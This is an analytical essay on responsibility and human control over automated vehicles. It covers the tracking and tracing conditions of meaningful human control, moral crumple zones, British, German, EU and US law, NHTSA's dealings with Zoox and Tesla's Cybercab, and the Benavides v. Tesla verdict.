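Meaningful human control is an attempt to prevent such gaps through design. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who offer one of the most detailed accounts, start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It says that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van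 den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a system that includes both people and machines.

The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car might similarly slow down near schools because of the road markings and then fail to slow for children on an unmarked street. Uber's car in Tempe failed to track an important reason because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

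The **tracing** condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose engineers know their software misses stationary lorries but think watching for them is the driver's job. The driver accepts the job but believes the software detects everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap, because neither the engineers nor the driver meets both parts of the condition.

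### Whose reasons should a car follow?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that either a person or software can drive. They rank reasons by how directly they bear on the car's movements. A driver's intention to steer right is the most direct, a plan to get home safely is less direct, and society's laws and values are the least direct.

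Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main example is the 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. The car responded to his immediate intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But it didn't respond to his broader intention to arrive safely. Its sensors didn't recognise the lorry, and it didn't slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control.

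Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a rule under which a car would obey the nearest reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. In their example, a tired man wants to drive past a crash without helping. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the law requires it. They don't insist on this rule, and say that a society could give drivers' own wishes more weight.

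John's car may be under meaningful human control even though it overrules the only person inside. A robotaxi that refused to take a protester to a demonstration could also meet the tracking condition, if the police's reasons were the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still be used for bad purposes. Their theory can help identify who controls a car, but passengers also need to know whether those people should control it.

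*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues, in a related objection, that a system must track the reasons that justify an action, and that tracking the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. It adds that tracking can help assign responsibility only if reasons can differ between people. According to many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, everyone has the same reasons. Anyone who accepts such a version would have to reject or revise this account of control.

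### Three cars and two conditions

The table applies both conditions to three cases. The verdicts are rough, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree.

| Case | Does the car track the relevant reasons? | Can we trace its behaviour to someone who understood it and accepted responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| A commuter using partial automation looks at a phone, and the car hits a stopped lorry | Poorly, because it responds to the commuter's hands but not to the wish to arrive safely | Only if the commuter knew the car's limits, or its makers accepted responsibility for them |
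| A robotaxi passes a school bus after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer | No, because it acts on the answer and not on the danger to the children | Possibly to the managers who decided that one answer was enough |
| A robotaxi with no data connection slows down for a cyclist and passes safely | Yes, in this situation | Yes, if someone who knew its limits approved it for that street and answers for the decision |

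The commuter's case depends on what happened before the trip. A driver who was properly trained, understood that the car could miss a lorry and still picked up the phone is to blame because of that choice, as the drunk driver is. Many private owners have had no such training, and the product's name may have misled them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that a manufacturer may know the limits of both its system and the people supervising it, but use its terms and conditions to make the driver responsible for them.

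The school bus case happened in Austin in January 2026. The assistant presumably wanted to keep the children safe, so the car acted against the assistant's reasons when it followed the answer. The public evidence doesn't show whether the tracing condition was met. The managers who designed the procedure may have considered the risk of a wrong answer and accepted responsibility for it. Or they may have relied on the assistant to be right while the assistant relied on the car to check, in which case perhaps nobody understood the whole arrangement.

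The robotaxi without a connection best meets both conditions, even though nobody could have intervened. It would do worse if it were programmed to stop in a motorway lane whenever it lost contact. Its behaviour would then track the company's wish to keep control of it, but not the passengers' and other drivers' interest in avoiding a crash.

### Why a hand on the wheel isn't the test

A person can affect what a machine does without having meaningful control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The operator causes the result but has no information on which to base a decision. A driver with both hands on the wheel may be in a similar position if the car turns towards a motorcyclist without warning, as it did in George and colleagues' simulator experiment.

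People can also have meaningful control from a distance, and long before the vehicle moves. A city whose automated shuttles can't deal safely with cyclists could put the two in separate lanes. The shuttles would then meet fewer situations they can't handle, so they would do better on tracking even with nobody on board. Tracing would still require someone who understood the shuttles' limits and accepted responsibility for relying on the lanes.

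A steering wheel may still be useful for safety, for instance when someone has to move a stalled car. But its presence doesn't show that the person behind it deserves the blame for a crash.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

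One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots wrongly raised the nose until the plane stalled. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The pilots had also spent much of their careers monitoring automation, which gave them little practice at recovering from a stall.

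Elish argues that the certification rules added to the problem. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A takeover request in a car could have the same effect. A manufacturer could show that its car gave ten seconds' warning, and an investigator might never ask whether ten seconds was enough for a person who had been reading.

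Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the harm came to light slowly, so investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public. The technicians also couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned. Moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly public accident.

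Within days of the Tempe crash, American television repeatedly showed a video of the safety driver looking down just before the impact. The city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the driver. The NTSB first described the software failures two months after the crash. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

She is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had more control than Elish's definition suggests. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, and she was streaming a television show. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But she didn't design the software, switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking system or decide that one operator per car was enough.

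A court trying the driver can examine whether she neglected her duty, but a prosecution isn't designed to divide the blame among everyone who contributed to the death. Any sentence should reflect only her fault. The case against her could therefore be justified and still mislead the public about why the pedestrian died. To correct that, investigators would have to examine Uber's decisions as closely as what the driver did in the last few seconds before the crash.

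### Does a human in the loop improve accountability?

A human improves accountability if the outcome depends on that person's decision, and if the person has the time, information, skill and authority to make it well. One way to check is to ask what a competent person in the same position could have done. In Austin, the robotaxi would have stayed behind the school bus if the assistant had answered correctly, so it makes sense to ask the assistant to explain the wrong answer, provided the images were clear enough.

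A monitor in the driver's seat of a robotaxi supervises the car but does not drive it, and the case for holding that person responsible is weaker. The monitor may wait a year for a dangerous failure and then have two seconds to respond. Under the ordinance that Minneapolis's mayor vetoed, the monitor could have been paid the minimum wage, and would probably have been the first person the police questioned after a crash. An attentive monitor might prevent some crashes, but in the others the main effect of having one could be that there is someone to charge or sue.

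Blaming the nearest human can also make the cars less safe. In an invented example, a company could spend $4 million to fix a fault that would otherwise cause crashes costing $10 million. If the company pays for all the crashes, it saves $6 million by fixing the fault. But if investigators blame the drivers, and the drivers' insurers pay 70 percent, the company's share falls to $3 million, and leaving the fault alone becomes cheaper than fixing it.

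Accountability is easier to establish for slower decisions. A manager who approves new software for a fleet may have weeks to study the test results, consult the engineers and limit where the cars drive, so that manager can reasonably answer for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to do more than identify someone to blame afterwards, because a person who understands the system and feels responsible for it can prevent harm.

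But a company could turn this manager into a moral crumple zone too, by requiring the manager's signature while senior staff set the release date. The manager needs the power to refuse to sign, and the company should record who overrules a refusal, so that investigators can find out who made the decision.

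## What the law requires of humans, vehicles and companies

After a crash, insurers need to know whom to pay and police need to know whom to ticket, so lawmakers have had to decide who counts as the driver of a self-driving car. They have also had to decide whether a human must be able to intervene. Britain, Germany and California have answered these questions differently. In the United States, Tesla and the federal regulator disagree about whether a car without a steering wheel or pedals is legal.

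### Does every vehicle need a driver?

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty to which Britain and Germany belong, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Since July 2022 an amendment, Article 34 bis, has treated this requirement as met while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with the vehicle and traffic rules of the country it is in. The exception applies only within that country, so German approval wouldn't entitle a robotaxi to carry passengers into Austria. The United States belongs to a 1949 treaty that also requires a driver, but American states have still allowed driverless cars.

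Other UN rules cover how manufacturers build vehicles. Countries that apply them approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. The driver may look away but must be able to intervene. The system must check that the driver is available, request a takeover when necessary, and stop the car if nobody responds.

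In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a wider regulation that would also cover cars without a driver. It would require a company to argue in a structured safety case that its system is safe, much as China's new standard does.

### Britain: a user-in-charge, or nobody

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person can sit behind the wheel without being responsible for the driving. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. Ministers must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

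Each authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If the system may need a human to take over, someone in the vehicle must act as the user-in-charge. This person must be fit and licensed to drive, but doesn't commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. This protection ends when the time allowed to respond to a takeover request runs out. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

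On a journey with no user-in-charge, everyone on board is a passenger, and a licensed operator must detect problems and respond to them. This is a duty to oversee the journey, so it could fit remote assistance like Waymo's, in which staff don't drive.

The regulator can fine these companies, order them to put things right, or suspend an authorisation. Companies commit a crime if they hide or falsify information that matters to safety, and the sentence can be heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. Each company must also nominate an individual who can be guilty of the same offence. That person could be blamed for failures they had little control over, but the Act gives them a defence if they took reasonable precautions.

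Most of this system isn't operating yet, and the government has been aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. It brought forward the permits for passenger services, which opened in May 2026. A permit exempts a company from taxi and bus laws written for human drivers, but it requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Without a permit, the safety drivers in Uber's London cars are still legally the drivers.

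Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, including anyone in the driver's seat. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can refuse or reduce payment to an insured person who altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

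This spares an injured pedestrian a technical lawsuit against a carmaker, but the insurer may still need to bring one. Britain's product liability law dates from 1987, and lawyers disagree about whether software sent over the air counts as a product under it.

### Germany's technical supervisor

In Germany, by contrast, someone who switches on a Level 3 system legally remains the driver, but since 2017 they have been allowed to turn their attention away from the road. They must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them to, or when it is obvious that they should.

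A 2021 law allows cars with no driver in areas that the authorities have approved. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a human who can be in a distant office. When the car can't continue by itself, it can propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also switch off the driving function at any time, and the car must then bring itself to a stop in a minimal risk condition.

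The supervisor doesn't need to watch the road continuously or have a steering wheel, so the delays that limit remote driving matter much less. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under a five-year trial regulation that has allowed it since December 2025 and treats the distant person as the driver.

The 2021 law also requires a car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its data connection. This kind of response may be how the Wuhan outage spread. German law reduces the danger by requiring the car to stop in the safest place it can reach, but if a hundred cars lost their connection together, each would still need a safe place to stop.

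Compensation is simpler because the vehicle's registered keeper, which for a robotaxi would normally be the fleet company, is liable for injuries that result from operating it, even if nobody was at fault. Only force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, excuses the keeper from paying people outside the car. Parliament doubled the liability limits for automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage. The keeper must also buy insurance that covers the technical supervisor.

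### What the EU's AI and product laws add

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this duty doesn't apply directly to a robotaxi, even one that nobody can override. The Act leaves most rules for vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, though the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The duty could apply to traffic management, because the Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management of road traffic. A city using such a system would have to assign people who could understand its output, override it and stop it. A tool that only suggests better signal timings might fall outside this definition, but a system that decides when it is safe to reverse a motorway lane would probably fall within it. EU law may therefore make it harder for a city to remove its human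 operators than for a company to remove the steering wheel from a vehicle.

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as the software is still under the manufacturer's control. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

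Few cyclists could prove a defect in a neural network. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules also help insurers, who can use the same law to claim from the manufacturer after paying the victim.

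### Federal cars and state drivers

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers, write traffic laws and decide most injury claims. This division worked well while the car and the driver were separate. An automated driving system is both vehicle equipment and the driver, so each level of government has some grounds to regulate it.

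The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. None of these standards sets a minimum for how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can order a recall only once it has evidence that the software has a dangerous defect.

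States regulate some of what federal law does not. InsideEVs notes that even with federal permission, Zoox would need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides in the state.

California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". An empty car therefore still has an operator, but an officer at the roadside can't hand that person a ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket.

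Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no fine and covers only violations that officers see, but the Department of Motor Vehicles can use it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. Losing access to a road can cost a large company far more than a ticket would, as it did for Waymo when the department barred its driverless cars from freeways in November.

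California requires a data link through which remote staff can follow the car's location and condition and talk to passengers, and the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The state doesn't require anyone to be able to drive the car remotely. Emergency officials can also order a company to direct its cars away from an area within two minutes. This could have helped the San Francisco fire crews if the cars had a working connection. The stricter rules in SB 1246 on remote staff and local technicians will apply from July 2028.

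Congress is considering several ways to replace this mixture of rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require companies to prepare a safety case and limit states' power to regulate how automated systems perform. It would also let NHTSA exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer from existing standards, instead of 2,500, which would make it much easier to remove manual controls. Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act would instead make companies define where and in what conditions their systems can operate, and keep the cars within those limits, whether or not they have steering wheels.

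### Zoox asks for permission

Many federal standards are written for cars with drivers. A brake standard requires a foot pedal, for example, and a visibility standard requires mirrors. A company that can't meet a standard may apply for a temporary exemption, which federal law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year.

Zoox applied for such an exemption. NHTSA (2026) published the application for comment in March and approved it at the end of July. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, lamps and windscreen wipers (NHTSA, 2026). Cruise had sought an exemption for a shuttle without manual controls but never received one, according to InsideEVs.

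To approve the request, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle as a whole was at least as safe as one that met every standard. That finding didn't cover whether the software drives as well as a person. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it can't demand a higher level of safety in an exemption decision. NHTSA had no standard for whether the software brakes at the right moment, though it could check whether the car stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal.

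The conditions of the exemption partly make up for this. Zoox must publish maps of where its cars operate, report crashes and inappropriate stops, and keep all its remote operators in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). It can't sell the cars to the public. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology improves. It can withdraw the exemption if serious problems appear. The agency therefore has more advance control over Zoox than over Waymo, whose cars have steering wheels and need no exemption.

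Such control might address a problem that Zoox's cars had already shown. In July, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told developers to stop their cars from interfering with police and firefighters. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke, Carrier Management reports.

Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety told Axios there was still no evidence that autonomous vehicles were safe. This is too sweeping, given Waymo's record, but it is a fair criticism of using Waymo's results as evidence that Zoox is safe, since Zoox has driven far less.

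### Tesla certifies its own car

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard rather than applying for an exemption, although the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial rides in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 vehicles, most of which weren't yet in service. Only 45 Cybercabs were on the Texas register that week, according to Mint.

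The dispute is over what "applicable" means. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Tesla is likely to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that performs the whole driving task. But the brake standard covers passenger cars in general and requires a foot control. Although that requirement does seem pointless in a car with no driver, Tesla would be assuming an exception that the regulator hasn't written.

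NHTSA is already writing that exception, and either side can use this in its argument. Tesla can say that NHTSA agrees the pedal serves no purpose in such a car. NHTSA can reply that it wouldn't need to change the rule if the rule didn't apply. The second argument seems stronger, because Zoox also needed an exemption from the brake standard for a car without pedals. NHTSA says the existing standards "remain in force" until it finishes changing them.

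On 10 September the agency turned its inquiry into a legal demand, sending Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully, Lambert reports. It asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to the car for certification, whether a human could drive it, and whether passengers could move it using the touchscreen, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026).

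A car fitted with a temporary pedal for testing might pass the brake standard, even though the car that passengers ride in has no pedal. If Tesla tested its car this way, the regulator would have to decide which version the certificate covers.

Tesla got an extension and answered by 30 October. It asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential, and only a 30-page guide for emergency workers is public, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The guide explains that emergency workers can move a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, from its touchscreen after a camera on the car verifies their identification. That would be useful at a fire, provided the car had power and the screen worked.

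Confidentiality makes Tesla's legal argument hard for outsiders to assess. Tesla may have good reason to protect its engineering data, but its interpretation of a public safety standard isn't a trade secret in the same sense. NHTSA can require Tesla to provide a public version of the argument.

| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Exemption from parts of eight standards | Tesla's own certificate |
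| Limit on numbers | 2,500 vehicles a year | None, if the certificate is valid |
| Sale to the public | Forbidden | Planned |
| Special conditions | Published maps, extra reports, remote operators in the United States | None from an exemption |
| Position in early December 2026 | Exemption in force | Inquiry open, with no finding |

Experts disagree with Tesla more openly than the regulator does. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted by Outlook Business, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. Lars Moravy, a Tesla engineering chief, has said the 2,500-vehicle limit wouldn't apply to the Cybercab.

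That limit wouldn't yet have stopped Tesla's service, since Texas listed 773 Cybercabs in mid-November. The ban on sales in Zoox's exemption would have been a bigger obstacle, because Tesla was taking orders from private buyers. Tesla avoided both restrictions and the wait for approval by certifying its own car, but it risked the regulator later finding its cars illegal.

By 3 December, the inquiry had produced no public news since Tesla's deadline, and the company planned to start Cybercab rides in Miami on 10 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. NHTSA hasn't found that the car breaks any standard. If NHTSA does, Tesla could challenge the finding in court.

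### New rules for brakes and lights

NHTSA could end much of the dispute over future cars by changing its standards. In June 2026 it proposed requiring a brake pedal only in vehicles with manual driving controls. A driverless car would still have to meet the current limit on stopping distance, and an on-board system would have to control its brakes, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. A car that could brake only on command from a remote office wouldn't comply.

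Removing the pedal might also prevent some crashes caused by passengers pressing it by accident or in a panic, but passengers could not use it in the rare cases when it would help.

In the brake test, testers measure stopping distance from when someone presses the pedal. If a vehicle has no pedal, they would measure it from when the automated system sends the electronic command to brake. This compares the brakes fairly but leaves out the time the system takes to decide. At 44 mph, a one-second braking delay like the one in Uber's Tempe car adds about 20 metres, which the test would not count.

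A second proposal would remove the requirement for driverless cars without manual controls to have a manual switch for turn signals, hazard lights or headlamp beams. Manufacturers could also fit cyan lamps to show that the automated system is driving, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The lamps would help police officers tell whether anyone is driving, but they would be optional, so officers couldn't assume that a car without one had a human driver. One member of the public also warned NHTSA that other drivers might cut in front of a car with the lamps because they expected it to brake for them.

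The comment period for the brake proposal closed in July, and the one for lighting closed in late November. IT之家 reports that by early December NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards, and Morrison expected final rules soon. NHTSA had not issued any of the final rules by then.

New rules wouldn't automatically make Tesla's existing Cybercabs legal, because a car normally has to meet the standards in force when it was built. NHTSA can excuse a violation that it considers inconsequential for safety. It has also changed its procedures so that an exemption can cover vehicles built before it was granted, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Tesla might therefore be able to keep its existing Cybercabs on the road even if NHTSA rejected the company's certificate.

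Writing a standard for the driving itself will take longer. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to develop tests of how automated systems perform. It has begun test-site trials that recreate situations at junctions using moving vehicles and pedestrians, IT之家 reports.

### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts can judge a driving system after a crash even if no federal standard covers the system. In the most important recent case, the vehicle was partially automated and a human was legally the driver.

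On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla, leaving 67 percent for McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

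| What Tesla was ordered to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The compensation covers only Tesla's third of the fault, so the jury must have put the full losses at about $129 million. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up more than four fifths of the total, so Tesla owes far more than one might expect given that McGee bore more of the fault.

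The verdict partly answers Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. McGee was careless, but the civil jury could also assign fault to the company for how it designed and sold the system he was using.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash, Curley (2026) reported on 9 November in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. No decision on the appeal had been reported by then.

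Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce support Tesla and say the verdict could discourage innovation, according to *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026). The Chinese outlet 快科技 reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

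The fear about innovation has some basis, since a company might hold back a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes. But the jury's finding was partly about how Tesla introduced its system, and a company can describe a system's limits honestly without making the technology worse. We also can't predict from this case how a jury would treat a robotaxi. It would have no driver to bear two thirds of the fault, although plaintiffs also couldn't claim that the company had misled the driver.

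### One collision under three laws

Suppose a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat turns across a cycle lane at dusk and breaks a cyclist's leg. Its software misjudged her speed. One company developed the car and its software, and another owns and runs the fleet. The cyclist's losses come to 100,000 in the local currency, and she is 20 percent at fault because she had no lights.

In Britain, assuming the 2024 Act is fully in force, the vehicle's insurer owes her £80,000. She has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is the authorised self-driving entity, the regulator can also penalise it for the way the car drove. If the fleet company is the licensed operator, it is accountable for how it oversaw the journey.

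In Germany, she can claim €80,000 directly from the fleet company's insurer, because the fleet company is the vehicle's keeper. She doesn't have to prove that anyone else was at fault, but her own fault reduces the payment. The insurer may try to recover the money from the developer under product liability law. The authorities can restrict or withdraw permission to operate the car. The technical supervisor faces consequences only if they neglected a duty.

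In California, the cyclist would have to claim against the companies and, if they didn't settle, sue them. She could argue that the software was defective or that one of the companies was careless. A jury might assign 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 20 percent to the fleet company and 20 percent to her. She would be entitled to $80,000, but getting it could take years and require expert witnesses. An officer who concluded that the car had made an illegal turn could send the manufacturer a notice.

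| | Britain, with the 2024 Act in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper's insurer | The company or companies she proves liable, or their insurers |
| What she must prove about the driving | That the car caused the accident | That operating the car caused the injury | A defect or carelessness |
| Who answers to the authorities for how the car drove | The authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer and keeper, within their own duties | The manufacturer |
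| Must a human be able to intervene? | A licensed operator must respond to problems | A technical supervisor must be able to stop the car | Remote staff must have a link to the car, but needn't be able to drive it |

The cyclist is owed the same share of her losses in Britain, Germany and California, but she has to prove less in Britain and Germany, whose systems are clearly better for her on this point. California's system has one advantage for everyone else, because a lawsuit can force a company to reveal how its software failed. An insurer that pays promptly may settle with the developer in private, and the public may never learn that the cars misjudge cyclists at dusk. Britain's 2024 Act provides for inspectors who can investigate such incidents without having to find anyone liable.

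If the car had instead stopped and requested help, and a remote worker had wrongly approved the turn, the British and German insurers would still pay. In California the cyclist could base a claim on the worker's carelessness, for which the employer would normally be liable, instead of having to prove a software defect. The worker would face the greatest personal legal risk in Germany, where the law gives the technical supervisor personal duties.
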